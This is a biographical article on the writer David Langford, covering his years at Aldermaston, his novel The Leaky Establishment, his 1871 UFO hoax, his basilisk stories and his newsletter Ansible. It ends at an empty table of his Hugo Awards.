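# David Langford: weapons physicist, science fiction critic and editor of Ansible

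## Oxford physics, the Aldermaston years and The Leaky Establishment

David Langford (born 10 April 1953) is a Welsh writer, critic and editor who works mainly in and around science fiction. He worked as a nuclear weapons physicist until 1980 and has lived by freelance writing and editing since. He publishes *Ansible*, a monthly science fiction newsletter, and co-edits *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. By Langford's own count, he has won 29 Hugo Awards, 21 of them as best fan writer.

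Fandom is the organised community of science fiction readers, with its own clubs, conventions and amateur magazines, called fanzines, which fans write and publish for one another. Members of Worldcon, the annual World Science Fiction Convention, vote each year on the Hugo Awards, which have categories for fiction, related works and fan activity. Much of what Langford has said about his early life appeared in fanzines and was meant to be funny, and his friends have written about him in the same spirit. Some of the jokes are based on true stories, and some probably aren't.

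### Newport and Oxford

Langford grew up in Newport, South Wales, the son of an accountant. In an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he told Justin Richards that a family friend let him read a run of the 1950s magazine *Galaxy* when he was quite small, and that an aunt pressed John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* on him. He read Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* at twelve. Science classes were the part of school that made most sense to him. He went from Newport High School to Brasenose College, Oxford, in 1971 and took his degree in physics in 1974.

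He found fandom almost at once. In *Getting Educated*, a comic memoir from 1983, Langford recalls seeing a cartoon of a grinning, one-eyed sphinx on the college noticeboard in his first week, with the word "SFinx" and no explanation. He saw the sphinx again at the fair for new students, on the stall of the Oxford University Speculative Fiction Group, which published a fiction magazine called *SFinx*, and he paid his subscription on the spot. Langford is deaf enough to need a hearing aid but had not mentioned it, so the other members took his silence at meetings for stupidity. He later got a better aid and became the group's president, and he writes that he made recitations of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark* compulsory. He went to his first convention in 1973. In his last year he met Hazel Salter, who followed him as president and whom he married in 1976.

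That same year, according to the memoir, he sold his first science fiction story and was "almost immediately" arrested for criminal damage and suspected links to the IRA. He gives no details. In *David Langford*, a tribute for an American convention's programme booklet, the novelist Christopher Priest (1998) describes visiting him at Oxford and watching him pull up the floorboards to show him home-made "fireworks" the size of footballs, with wire fuses. Both men are plainly playing for laughs, but their stories fit together rather well. If the arrest happened, it didn't stop the Ministry of Defence from hiring him in 1975.

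### The job at Aldermaston

Langford worked for the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment (AWRE) at Aldermaston, Berkshire, where Britain designed its nuclear warheads. It dated from 1950 and, according to a contributor to the *London Review of Books* who grew up a few miles away, kept that name until 1987, when the government combined it with the two ordnance factories that made nuclear weapons. It has been called AWE ever since. Stephen White's *Physicists at Aldermaston* (2007), an insider's account from a much later period, describes work on the detonation of explosives, the behaviour of materials under extreme strain, radiation physics and computer modelling, with roughly equal numbers of theorists and experimenters.

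Langford seems to have worked on the computing side. His standard biographical note gives only his title, weapons physicist, and the dates, 1975 to 1980. *Getting Educated* adds "five years' hard labour on the Aldermaston computers". In his 1983 fanzine *Cloud Chamber 21*, he remembers having enormously powerful computers at his disposal, but he had to program them in FORTRAN, which he regarded as a fossil, and put up with day-long breakdowns and long queues of users. He doesn't say what he was calculating.

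He is much more forthcoming about the working conditions. Union rules divided the staff into typing and non-typing grades, and as a scientist Langford was forbidden to touch a typewriter, though he hated writing by hand. He got up at seven to catch a works bus full of smokers. On the way home, security police might seize and search him in case, as he puts it, he had a cruise missile in his underpants. The searches were evidently real, since he later complained about them in print. White reports that many scientists at Aldermaston compare it to being back at university with better pay, but Langford calls it "horrible and grotty".

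Langford first lived in a hostel, Boundary Hall. In *How Unlike the Home Life of Our Own Dear Queen*, a selection from his fanzine *Twll-Ddu*, he recounts leaving it in a parody of a prisoner-of-war film, in which an Escape Officer tells him that the only way out is to get married. He and Hazel bought a house in the spring of 1976 and married that June. He says his colleagues' wedding present was tranquillisers, though this may be a joke.

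Priest also says that Langford spent most of five years taking the minutes of two policy committees, and got the job because he was the only deaf person in the room. Langford really is deaf, but the story is a friend's joke, from an essay in which Priest professes to be forbidden to reveal what the initials AWE stand for. In his own recollections in *Getting Educated* and *Cloud Chamber 21*, Langford describes working at a computer and mentions no committees.

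By 1980 Langford had begun another career, having in 1979 published *War in 2080*, a book on future weapons, and founded *Ansible*. When readers suggested that he turn the newsletter into a British counterpart of *Locus*, the American science fiction trade magazine, he declined in *Ansible 13*, saying that he "gave up work to be a full-time writer" and not a full-time publisher (Langford, 1980).

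Langford wanted to write, but it is less clear whether he also wanted to stop working on bombs. Priest says that "human conscience and the need for a living wage" drove him out. Priest can't be serious about the wage, since most of *Cloud Chamber 21* is a lament about publishers who hadn't paid Langford, and in it Langford admits to thinking "almost fondly" of a Civil Service salary. Conscience is harder to judge. The grievances Langford lists are the searches, the bus and the typing ban. He mentions that his mother was pleased when he left, but also that he had carefully fed her radiation scares beforehand. When Richards asked what he would be if he weren't a writer, he answered that he would probably be in some version of the Aldermaston job, the one he had "escaped from" in order to "starve as a freelance writer". None of this sounds like a man who resigned on principle, but a comic fanzine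 is an unlikely place to describe a moral crisis, and the novel offers more evidence.

### The Leaky Establishment

*The Leaky Establishment* grew out of the body searches at AWRE, which Langford attacked in a short piece he sold to *New Scientist* around March 1982. He was nervous enough to sign it "Roy Tappen", a pseudonym he had used before. Later that year, as he tells it in *Cloud Chamber 21*, he took some book outlines to the publisher Frederick Muller, where the editor, Katie Cohen, dismissed them and asked for a novel. In desperation he recited a garbled version of the article, promised something like Tom Sharpe (a writer of bawdy English farces) with nuclear weapon cores, and found that he had agreed to write it. He considered using a pseudonym again, but AWRE had not complained about the article, and after a year of dithering he chose his own name out of vanity. He spent the summer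 of 1983 on the book, and Muller published it in 1984, with Roy Tappen as its hero.

Tappen is a scientist at the Nuclear-Utilization Technology Centre at Robinson Heath, a name that reverses that of Heath Robinson, the cartoonist of absurd contraptions. He steals some office furniture. The blurb, which FictionDB's *The Leaky Establishment* page reprints, puts quotation marks around "harmless" when describing this theft, because he has also unknowingly brought home the plutonium core of a nuclear warhead, which weapons designers call a "pit". Horrified, he decides to put it back. But as Christian Sauve explains in *The Leaky Establishment, David Langford*, the centre has upgraded the sensors at its gates over the weekend, so he can no longer bring the plutonium in unnoticed. Tappen can't easily own up either, because an employee there who mislays a calculator is in serious trouble.

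The rest of the plot follows Tappen's failed attempts to smuggle the warhead in. Rich Horton, in *Reinstituted Review* (2026), a reposting of a review from about 2001, says that Tappen's wife leaves because she doesn't want to sleep in the same house as a warhead, and that a computer programmer friend helps him unwillingly. Tappen also has to deal with a suspicious but stupid security officer, a journalist who believes every hoax Tappen feeds him, and a succession of silly bosses. Horton describes a neighbour who campaigns against nuclear weapons and tinkers with alternative energy, whereas Sauve describes the neighbour as a fellow nuclear scientist who starts remarking on the radiation coming from Tappen's house. Towards the end, as the blogger Grumpy Old Bookman recounts in *Ansible, Langford and sci fi* (2004), someone accidentally fires nuclear missiles at Stockholm, and the city survives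 only because a sort of football has replaced the real warhead.

This is neat satire on security. The real guards at Aldermaston searched people on their way out. Security at Robinson Heath fails to stop something from being taken out, then obstructs the one man trying to repair the damage. Because the rules punish small lapses harshly, everybody also has a reason to hide a large one. Langford's security men are comic rather than sinister. In a line that Jocelyn Payne quoted in *Dr Dobb's Journal*, they regard a safety infraction with the disdain of "a chef discovering fruit bats in the ananas au kirsch".

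The scientists come off no better. Tom Easton reviewed a reissue for the magazine *Analog* in January 2002, soon after a fuss about sloppy security at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He thought the book cast "a very chilly eye" on experts who have handled dangerous materials for so long that they recklessly neglect ordinary precautions. The plot depends on this carelessness, because staff who still feared plutonium would not lose a warhead core. The theme had a real precedent at Aldermaston. In December 1978, while Langford worked there, the *New Statesman* published *Risks at Aldermaston*, a report on safety records that, according to a summary of the article, betrayed a "dangerous lack of concern for public welfare".

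Langford usually denies that *The Leaky Establishment* is autobiographical, with a straight face and no expectation of being believed. On his web page for the novel, he calls it "wholly coincidental" that the author had been a weapons physicist at Aldermaston. At Ansible Editions, his own small press, any suggestion of autobiography is "strenuously no-commented". He told Richards it was a novel about the place, "or rather a place which is officially totally different". He answered seriously at least once, for the reference entry *Langford, David 1953- (William Robert Loosley)*, where he said that the book "draws on autobiographical material" about his former work and makes "certain points about the psychological effects of such employment". Sauve directs readers who want the facts behind the fiction to Langford's essay "The Final Drips", in his collection *The Silence of the Langford*.

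Langford did not tell the reference work what the points were. The best clue is a review by the novelist Mary Gentle in the British magazine *Interzone*. Gentle found the tone mostly light, but noticed several moments when Tappen stops dashing about and sees what a lunatic world he is helping to run. His evasions and practical jokes are then a way of fighting back, and he laughs to keep from crying. Gentle thought more of this would have made the humour blacker. If that is what Langford meant, Priest's remark about conscience deserves more credit than its delivery suggests, though it is still a guess that Langford shared Tappen's feelings.

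Langford's page for the novel collects press notices, nearly all warm because he chose them himself. The most surprising is from Aldermaston's own house journal, *AWRE News*, which called the book "an agreeable romp." Aldermaston had produced an unclassified internal newsletter since November 1953, as a defence minister told Parliament in Hansard (1997). The review suggests that his old employer, or at least the newsletter's editor, took the satire in good humour. The *Morning Star*, a left-wing daily, was more alarmed, calling the book "very funny and very frightening" and pointing out where Langford used to work.

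The less favourable criticism is that the book is too dense. Horton found it hilarious page by page, but "almost too densely so, in that as a novel it loses momentum". A reviewer in the first issue of *Thurb* (1984) had made much the same complaint when the hardback was new, citing long sentences packed with carefully chosen adjectives, dialogue that seems rehearsed, and a manner that Langford had previously used only in small doses. That last point probably explains the problem, because a joke in every line suits a four-page fanzine article better than a 200-page plot. Sauve, however, praised the pacing and thought the book proved that Langford could sustain a full-length work. Horton's judgement that the bureaucratic habits "ring very true indeed" carries more weight than most reviewers' would, because he had worked summers at two American national laboratories, Fermilab and Argonne.

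Sphere published a paperback in 1985, and the novel then went out of print. Langford complained that American editors would call his comic novels brilliant and hilarious, then add that the US public wouldn't understand them. In 2001 a new British small press, Big Engine, revived the book with an introduction by Terry Pratchett, the author of the Discworld comic fantasies. "This was the book I meant to write," Pratchett said. He had the background for it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Pratchett, Terry* records that he worked until 1987 as a publicity officer for the Central Electricity Generating Board, covering an area with three nuclear power stations. Big Engine soon failed, but the American imprint Cosmos reissued the book in 2003, and Ansible Editions published it as an ebook in 2013. Langford told Richards that it was still earning royalties, perhaps because of Pratchett's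 introduction.

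## Freelance books, stories and software

Langford left Aldermaston without another salaried job lined up, and for the next decade he took on most kinds of paid writing. *Langford, David 1953- (William Robert Loosley)* lists eleven books between 1981 and 1988, several written with friends, along with a BBC radio script and columns for games and computer magazines. From 1985 he also ran a software company.

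Langford's freelance income was unreliable. In 1982 he, Peter Nicholls and Brian Stableford published *The Science in Science Fiction*, which won a European award. They wrote it for a packager, a firm that commissions and designs a book, then sells it ready-made to a publisher. Langford told a convention audience in *A Load of Crystal Balls*, a comic talk from 1985, that the packager made more than £100,000 from the book and owed the authors no royalties. Nicholls consulted a lawyer, who apparently told him the three authors couldn't afford to sue.

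### Futurology

Langford wrote *War in 2080* (1979), his first solo book, while he was still at Aldermaston. He says on his web page for the book that he drew heavily on the speculations of science fiction writers. The book starts with the weapons of its day and the near future, then moves on to wars between planets and between stars, with death rays and planet-busting bombs. Langford asks what strategy and supply lines such wars would need. He assumes throughout that civilisation will spread too fast for the military to destroy it.

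In August 1980 Langford issued an errata sheet for *War in 2080* that added a paragraph on cruise missiles. He thought they might "reign supreme for years or decades", but that ground-based lasers or tiny "intelligent" interceptors, far cheaper than those needed against intercontinental missiles, would eventually threaten them. Elsewhere on the sheet he noted that a large laser had already destroyed a small anti-tank missile a kilometre away, under ideal conditions. The forecast has held up fairly well. Cruise missiles are still in heavy use, and both lasers and cheap interceptors now exist, though armies have mostly used them against slow drones. Although Langford's day job was nuclear weapons, he also had to correct a thousandfold error, changing "nearly 43 kilotons" to "some 43 megatons".

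His next book, *Facts and Fallacies* (1981, with Chris Morgan), was a collection of other people's mistakes and failed predictions. *The Third Millennium* (1985), which he wrote with Stableford, is a history of the years 2000 to 3000, written as if at the end of that period. The packager Shuckburgh Reynolds came up with the idea. Stableford handled the biology, politics, economics and philosophy, and Langford handled the physics. They insisted to the packager that they were offering "speculation – not prediction", and were appalled when the American dust jacket carried the claim that they believed they could predict the next thousand years.

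The most precise forecast in *The Third Millennium* has failed. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book has Israel explode a small nuclear device above the Libyan city of Sabha in 2011. Libya did have a war that year, but NATO's aircraft dropped conventional bombs. The climate forecast has been more accurate. *The Third Millennium* puts a runaway greenhouse effect and melting icecaps near the start of the millennium and an ice age at the end, which Langford described as sitting on a thousand-year fence. The warming and the melting have arrived, though "runaway" is too strong. The book also predicts a worldwide grid of fusion power stations, with electricity too cheap to meter. No such grid exists, but there is still plenty of time for one to be built.

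The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer dismissed *The Third Millennium* (1985) as "cheerful fantasies" for engineers "who forget how much of human life does not compute". Langford replied in a talk that nobody can write a history reaching the year 3000 without some optimism about the next few decades. More bluntly, he said that whenever a doomsday weapon went off, the contract saved the world, because it specified nine more centuries. It's a good joke, but it also describes a real flaw in the book as a forecast, since the authors had ruled out the worst outcomes before they started.

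They did not control the pictures either. An artist illustrated the feeble failure of a fusion reactor with a gigantic fireball, and Langford had about three minutes to think of a caption that would excuse it. Over the telephone, he dictated a caption describing it as a propaganda picture from an anti-nuclear group in 2091.

The publisher Malcolm Edwards commissioned Langford to write *The End of Harry Potter?* (2006), about how J. K. Rowling might finish her series. Rowling published the last volume in 2007.

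### The 1871 hoax

David & Charles published *War in 2080* and Langford's most successful hoax, a fake Victorian account of a meeting with aliens, in the same year. His editor suggested the idea, as Langford explains in *Albatross! Albatross!*, a confession he wrote for the magazine *Fortean Times*. Langford had some practice at fakes, having contributed in 1978 to a mock edition of the *Necronomicon*, the sanity-destroying book that H. P. Lovecraft invented for his horror stories.

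Langford's witness, William Robert Loosley (1838–1893), was a real undertaker, builder and carpenter in High Wycombe, Buckinghamshire, and an ancestor of Langford's wife, Hazel. In the story, Loosley sees a shooting star come down on a nearby hill on 4 October 1871. He goes to the woods in daylight and meets machines, which take samples of his tissue and try to communicate through a display of lights. Loosley writes down what he saw without understanding it and hides the manuscript in the secret drawer of a desk he has made. His great-great-granddaughter inherits the desk a century later. Hazel really had inherited such a desk, with a secret compartment.

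Langford borrowed the style from documents of the period and from Thackeray's novel *The Adventures of Philip*. He added a commentary under his own name, playing a cautious modern physicist who notices that the lights make sense only in terms of nuclear physics and quantum mechanics, which nobody knew in 1871. The trick works because Loosley never claims to have seen anything scientific, so a reader who spots the physics with Langford's help feels that he has found independent evidence. Langford made this persona somewhat sceptical, and people later denounced him for doubting Loosley.

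According to the reference entry, whose title gives Loosley as one of his pen names, he was also reacting against novels in which humans and aliens get from first greetings to advanced physics within a few pages. His own aliens fail to make themselves understood.

David & Charles could not decide whether to market *An Account of a Meeting with Denizens of Another World, 1871* as fiction or fact and, according to Langford, barely sold it. The jacket had a few clues that it was fiction, including frequent mentions of science fiction in the editor's biography. Priest reviewed the book for a national newspaper and did not realise at first that his friend Langford had written all of it, but says he "smelt a rat just in time".

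In 1980 Jill Watt, a descendant of Loosley, was about to publish his wife's recipe notebook when she added a startled note about his adventure. Nigel Blundell and Roger Boar retold the story as fact in *The World's Greatest UFO Mysteries* (1983) and reprinted the passage in *The World's Strangest Mysteries* (1987). Langford confessed in *New Scientist* on 26 May 1988, and says he then sent a copy of the confession to anyone who enquired.

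The most famous person fooled was Whitley Strieber, an American novelist known for his claim that aliens had abducted him. Strieber had read Blundell and Boar. According to Langford, Strieber wrote to the publishers to check the incident, got no reply, and put it into *Majestic* (1989), his novel about the supposed crash of a flying saucer at Roswell, New Mexico. In the novel, it forms part of an American intelligence report from 1947. Langford protested, and the paperback has a tiny credit to him on the copyright page. He had heard that Strieber was furious with him for ignoring the letter, which Langford says he never saw. Langford had confessed in *New Scientist* a year before *Majestic* appeared, but Strieber could have known only if he had happened to see that issue.

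The story continued to circulate after the confession. In August 1995 a columnist on the *Bucks Free Press*, Loosley's local paper, retold it as a true mystery and credited the commentary to a "Dan Harleyford". Langford writes that one believer accused him of taking large sums from the CIA for his part in the cover-up, and that a man who had hoped to turn the book into an opera lost interest when he learned it was fiction.

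### Novels, parodies and basilisks

*The Space Eater* (1982) was Langford's one serious science fiction novel. It grew out of a short story and concerns unlikely branches of physics that would allow more destruction than anything at Aldermaston. The critic Michael Cule thought its "chief flaw is its uneven tone", because the hero starts as a mindless killer and turns into a nice man for no particular reason. It sold in America, where publishers had turned down Langford's comic novels.

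Parody suited him better. *The Dragonhiker's Guide to Battlefield Covenant at Dune's Edge: Odyssey Two* (1988) collects his imitations of well-known science fiction, fantasy and detective writers. He later included it in *He Do the Time Police in Different Voices* (2003). He also wrote two novels with John Grant, the disaster spoof *Earthdoom!* (1987) and the horror spoof *Guts* (2001).

Other writers know Langford best for his basilisk stories, which are hardly funny. Basilisks are images that kill or disable anyone who looks at them. The name comes from a mythical reptile with a deadly gaze, but the idea comes from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on logic and the mind. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hofstadter compares this to a recording that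 a record player can't play because the vibrations destroy the machine. Langford said in Liptak's *Author Spotlight* that this made him wonder about images that human "optical software" can't process.

He described the mechanism in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, a 1999 article for the gadget magazine *T3*. The picture that reaches the retina is rather poor, and the optic nerves and brain do an enormous amount of work to make sense of it. Langford imagined someone designing an image that works like a Trojan horse, a harmful program that a computer accepts because it looks harmless. The image would enter through the eye, the brain would start to decode it like any other shape, and the decoding would bring down the whole system. Nobody who saw the image could refuse to decode it, because people don't choose whether to recognise what they see.

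The stories' premise is logically unsound. Gödel showed that a system can't prove certain statements, but he didn't show that encountering one causes a breakdown, and logicians read such statements without harm. Langford admits that his ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility". The reader only has to accept the premise for a few pages, and Langford then works out its consequences quite strictly.

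"BLIT" appeared in *Interzone* in the autumn of 1988. The title stands for the Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, named after its inventor. A racist terrorist called Robbo sprays the Parrot, an image that kills people who look at it, through a stencil onto walls in a mostly Asian district. He wears goggles that break up his view. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four of them die when they look at the stencil. Robbo expects to get off with a fine for graffiti, since no law covers the weapon and nobody can examine the evidence and live. But he has seen pieces of the Parrot through his goggles many times, and in his cell he can't stop himself from putting them together in his memory, which kills him.

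A sequel, "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990), follows the deputy director of the secret laboratory where Berryman worked, who is infatuated with Berryman and stages disasters to protect the laboratory's budget. After the image Berryman created kills him, the deputy director posts copies of it to possible terrorists and then looks at the screen himself. The laboratory, like Aldermaston, is nearer to the Thames Valley than to Cambridge.

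In *comp.basilisk FAQ*, which *Nature* published in December 1999, people have got used to the damage already done. The story is written as answers to frequently asked questions in an internet discussion group. Many countries execute people for posting images. Television no longer exists, and websites and emails contain only plain text. The Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, contains two families of basilisk, and the moderators won't say where. They also forbid any more messages about the coincidence that the novel *Macroscope*, which features a mind-destroying signal, came out in the same month as Monty Python's sketch about a fatally funny joke. Langford had told *T3* readers about this coincidence that year.

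The FAQ is grimmer for readers who remember Langford's old job as a weapons physicist. After Berryman's death, the second basilisk comes from Lawrence Livermore, a real American laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. Once one group shows that the weapon is possible, others build their own, and copies of the first have already leaked.

*Different Kinds of Darkness* (2000), which won the Hugo for best short story the following year, is the gentlest of the series. Jonathan and his friends live in a world where everything outside their windows is black, and no torch can light it. They notice that teachers can see in this darkness and that a mirror inside it reflects a torch beam back out, so light can evidently pass through it even though the children can't see through it. They have also found a strange picture in the school photocopier and formed a secret club whose members compete to stare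 at it. Most last about ten seconds before the shaking gets too bad, but one boy, Khalid, reaches twenty.

The picture is a basilisk called the Trembler, which causes convulsions. When a new member has a fit, the head teacher confronts the club, and Jonathan works out that the darkness is inside their heads. Their parents have agreed to have chips fitted to the children's optic nerves, and the chips blot out any place where a terrorist might have left a lethal image. The children see at once that the school also uses the chips to keep them out of certain corridors, and the head avoids the point. Then somebody pins the Parrot to the school door. It kills the caretaker, but Jonathan crumples it up and survives, because the club's game has worked like a vaccine. As a reward, the teachers reprogram his chip, and he sees a sunset through the window.

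Langford has been modest about his originality. His *Basilisks* entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists many forerunners. The closest is Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), about a riddle that sends people into comas, which Cherniak tentatively explains as a Gödel sentence for the human mind. Even the logical explanation was ten years old when "BLIT" appeared. Langford mostly added a practical element, a weapon that anyone could copy with a stencil and a can of paint.

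He rates the stories "mildly influential", which seems about right. Bruce Sterling, one of the founders of cyberpunk, sent him a fan letter. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character scares off possible spies by threatening to display the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". The heroine of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) dismisses the Langford hack as "just a viral meme in its own right", an old joke that wastes everyone's time because nobody dares to ignore it. Langford's list of his online writings also includes several references by Charles Stross, among them a "Langford Death Parrot" in *The Fuller Memorandum*. Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) and Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) have similar devices, which Langford mentions in his entry without claiming credit.

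### Robots that think too hard

Langford often joked about artificial minds. His best joke on the subject is *Dangerous Thoughts* (1990), a mock-scientific paper about Isaac Asimov. Asimov had written one series full of intelligent robots and another, set much later, with none. In 1982 he said that both belonged to the same history, and Langford tries to explain where the robots went.

Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains, which work by creating and destroying positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. When a positron meets an electron, the pair turns into gamma rays with a total energy of 1.022 million electronvolts. A brain doing this billions of times a second would irradiate everybody in the room, especially when it was thinking. So humanity must have banned robots as a health hazard, even though Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being.

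Langford then raises an objection to his own theory. In Asimov's stories, strong radiation makes robot brains seize up, so the robots' own radiation should disable them. He answers that gamma rays from outside create extra positrons in the brain's platinum, which the robot experiences as irrational thoughts. It investigates, realises that it has been breaking the First Law all its life, and dies from the discovery. The particle physics is correct, and the rest is a pedantic joke about Asimov's careless premise.

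Langford had already offered his own version of Asimov's laws in the 1985 talk. Under these laws, a robot spares authorised government personnel, kills intruders, and defends itself with lethal force because it is "bloody expensive". *The Third Millennium* also has a robot that reads a lot of Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal.

### Ansible Information and the computer magazines

Langford's experience with computers did bring in some money. He and Priest started Ansible Information in 1985 and sold utilities, small programs that help people use their computers. Priest remembers the work as "rather dire and discouraging". They printed manuals by the dozen, repeatedly recompiled programs, and answered letters from obtuse customers and from the lawyers of bigger software companies. To amuse themselves, they filled the manuals with in-jokes for science fiction fans. Most of the programs were fairly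 serious, but Langford also wrote some called Menace, FontRot and Drivel, and Priest declines to say what these were for.

According to the reference entry, Langford was a partner in the business until 1987, its managing director until 1992, and its sole proprietor after that. This suggests the partnership became a limited company and then a one-man firm. Priest stayed for several years; Langford's index of his writings credits both men with a company newsletter in 1990. Ansible Information also published two collections of Langford's book reviews.

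Langford's computer columns began slightly earlier, with "Ziggurat" in *Popular Computing Weekly* in 1984. That year he and Charles Platt also published *Micromania*, a book about home computers. From 1985 to 1988 he wrote "Disinformation" for *Apricot File*, a magazine for owners of the British-made Apricot computers. His longest-running column was in *8000 Plus*, later *PCW Plus*, a magazine for users of the Amstrad PCW, a cheap word processor. It ran, with some gaps, from the first issue in October 1986 to the last at Christmas 1996, and he revived it in a small-press magazine, *PCW Today*, from 1998 to 2002. Ansible Information has since ceased trading. Langford collected the columns in *The Apricot Files* (2007) and *The Limbo Files* (2009).

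## Ansible and the 29 Hugo Awards

Langford won 27 of his 29 Hugos for fan activity, including six for *Ansible*. He started the newsletter in 1979 and has edited it ever since, apart from a four-year break.

### The earlier fanzines

He already had plenty of experience with fanzines by then. Fancyclopedia's *Dave Langford*, an entry in a fan-written reference work on fandom, lists three that he began in 1976: *Twll-Ddu* (roughly "black hole" in Welsh); *Cloud Chamber*, which he still publishes; and *Drilkjis*, which he produced with Kevin Smith until 1982. In 1979 he and Smith also put out a hoax called *Another Bloody Fanzine*.

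*Twll-Ddu* seems to have made his name. It won the Nova Award, a British fanzine prize, in 1977. Two years later it reached the Hugo shortlist, as did Langford in the fan writer category. In 1980 he won a Fan Activity Achievement Award, and fans elected him to the TransAtlantic Fan Fund, which pays for a fan to cross the ocean to a convention. He went to the Worldcon in Boston that year but didn't publish his trip report, *The Transatlantic Hearing Aid*, until 1985.

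### Fifty issues, a gap and a single sheet

*Ansible* succeeded *Checkpoint*, a newsletter in which Peter Roberts had covered British science fiction news since 1971. Roberts decided that 100 issues were enough. In an interview for Locus' *Spotlight on* (2011), Langford said that Roberts "instructed me to take over" and gave him the subscriber list. Langford named the new newsletter after the device in Ursula K. Le Guin's novels that sends messages instantly between the stars. By the time of the interview, he was approaching issue 287 and wished he had been sensible enough to stop at 100 too.

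The first issue of *Ansible* came out in August 1979 at Seacon '79, the Worldcon in Brighton. According to Langford, the early issues copied the format of *Checkpoint*, with several quarto pages run off on a duplicator, though he later moved to lithographic printing. He reached issue 50 in August 1987 at Conspiracy, the next British Worldcon, where he was the fan guest of honour and won Hugos for both the newsletter and his writing. He then stopped publishing it, and says only that the editor was "weary".

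In October 1991 he revived *Ansible* as a single sheet of A4, printed on both sides, and it has appeared monthly ever since, with occasional extra issues given half numbers, such as 53½. The second series has probably lasted so much longer than the first because one person can fill two pages a month and a single sheet is cheap to copy and post.

For years a copy shop in Reading printed Ansible. When Langford was taking copies to the monthly London fan gathering, he had them printed on the way at a shop off Tottenham Court Road. Since the pandemic he has used his own printer. Volunteers distributed it in North America, Australia and Birmingham. Anyone else can have a paper copy in return for a stamped addressed envelope or, according to the heading of each issue, an absurd alternative that changes every month. In 1996 Le Guin asked what she could send from Oregon, and offered fir trees or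 fish.

The novelist Charles Stross put *Ansible* on the internet for several months in 1993, before Langford learned to do it himself. Glasgow University then hosted it for many years. Most of the first series had never existed in electronic form, so twenty volunteers retyped or scanned the old issues, and Langford finished the job in 1997. The whole run is now free to read on his site, and each new issue also goes out as a plain-text email. From August 1992 to September 2022, the magazine *Interzone* printed a digest of the newsletter called "Ansible Link".

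### What goes into an issue

Langford scans the news himself but relies heavily on readers, who send him press cuttings, reports of deaths, misprints and bad sentences. He prints a sender's initials after the item and lists the full names at the end of the issue. In *Ansible 466* (May 2026) he thanked two dozen people and publications. One of them, Andrey Meshavkin, had evidently told him about all five Russian and Belarusian deaths in that issue.

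Langford says that *Ansible* generally has no fiction, reviews, interviews or advertisements, and no announcements of book deals or new books. It lists only conventions in the British Isles, apart from Worldcons and their European equivalent. The newsletter is free, though he asks for donations, and the notes at the end of the email edition suggest buying his books instead.

The rest of *Ansible* is news, obituaries and gossip. In *Me and Thog*, a 1998 piece for Terry Pratchett's fans, Langford mentioned a comparison with the British satirical magazine *Private Eye* and added "without the reverent good taste". Both have short items, running headings and foolish press cuttings followed by a dry remark. *Ansible*'s gossip is gentler these days. The author news for May 2026 includes a Brazilian designer's new typeface named after Le Guin and C. J. Cherryh's sad announcement that she was retiring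 from fiction.

That issue opens with a report on Eastercon, the British national convention, where 813 people had collected their badges. News of authors, living and dead, follows in alphabetical order. Mary Shelley appears because an AI detector had classified the opening of a chapter of *Frankenstein* as entirely AI-written. Langford jokes that *Hamlet* has likewise turned out to consist largely of quotations.

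A long list of events follows, under a heading that changes every month but always starts with "con". In May it was "Contumacity". The rest of the news goes under "Infinitely Improbable", a phrase from Douglas Adams. Some of the departments in this section are decades old. "As Others See Us" collects outsiders' remarks about science fiction, most of them sneers. The May issue had a variant, "As Others Explain Us", for a BBC article that called Worldcon "an early form of Comicon". "The Dead Past" reprints items from ten and thirty years earlier.

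The obituaries take up the most room. There were 34 in May, nearly all a single sentence giving the person's dates, nationality, best-known work and age at death. Half of these people had worked in film or television, although h2g2's *Ansible*, an entry in a user-written online guide, described the newsletter in 2010 as focusing on printed science fiction. Langford rarely adds anything personal, but he did for the novelist Ian Watson, a friend since the 1970s, and for Stan Eling, a Birmingham fan who had made him feel welcome at his first Novacon in 1973.

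### Thog's Masterclass

*Ansible*'s best-known department is "Thog's Masterclass", a collection of unfortunate sentences from published fiction. Langford told *Locus* that the prose in it is "differently good". He explains in *Thogomized!* that Thog the Mighty, the barbarian who supposedly chooses the sentences, is officially the creation of John Grant, who co-wrote *Earthdoom!* and *Guts* with Langford.

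Many of the sentences have grammatical mistakes. Brian Aldiss described a woman's earrings as "made in an obscure country which rattled when she laughed", so that the country rattles instead of the earrings. Others use far-fetched comparisons. In the May 2026 issue, a wagon in a James R. Silke novel "lurched forward like an armadillo trying to mate with a very fast duck". Thog is also fond of body parts that seem to act on their own. The novelist Adam Roberts read all five volumes of Stephen R. Donaldson's "Gap" series and sent in many examples, including one about a man whose hands "thrashed like dying fish at the end of his arms".

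Langford doesn't spare his friends, and has quoted Pratchett's "Granny genteelly covered her hand with her mouth". The selection isn't always fair, because a sentence can look sillier out of context and some of the writers were joking. "Dorcas's moustache revolved", another of May's specimens, comes from a comic detective novel by Robert Robinson, who presumably meant it to be funny.

In February 2026, Langford wrote in the diary on the *Ansible* site (2026) that he suspected the newsletter was "becoming less cheerful as time goes by". He used to look through online news for odd and comic stories, but the amount of depressing and enraging news had "poisoned" the task. He asked readers to send in funny items, and they seem to have helped, since the May issue has plenty. He was too ill to work for about a week in late August and nearly missed an issue, but September's came out on the first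 of the month. He published issue 472 on Monday 2 November because he never publishes on a weekend or a bank holiday.

The latest issue, *Ansible* 473 (December 2026), leads with M. John Harrison, whose post-apocalyptic novel *The End of Everything* had won the £50,000 Booker Prize. The prize's chief executive called him the first winner from the "bona fide" science fiction world. Langford, who has spent decades collecting literary people's sneers, had also found a *New York Times* reviewer who described Tolkien's devotees as suffering from "Long Tolkien".

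### The 29 Hugos

The Science Fiction Awards Database, which the *Locus* foundation runs, agrees with Langford's own count.

| Category | Wins | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
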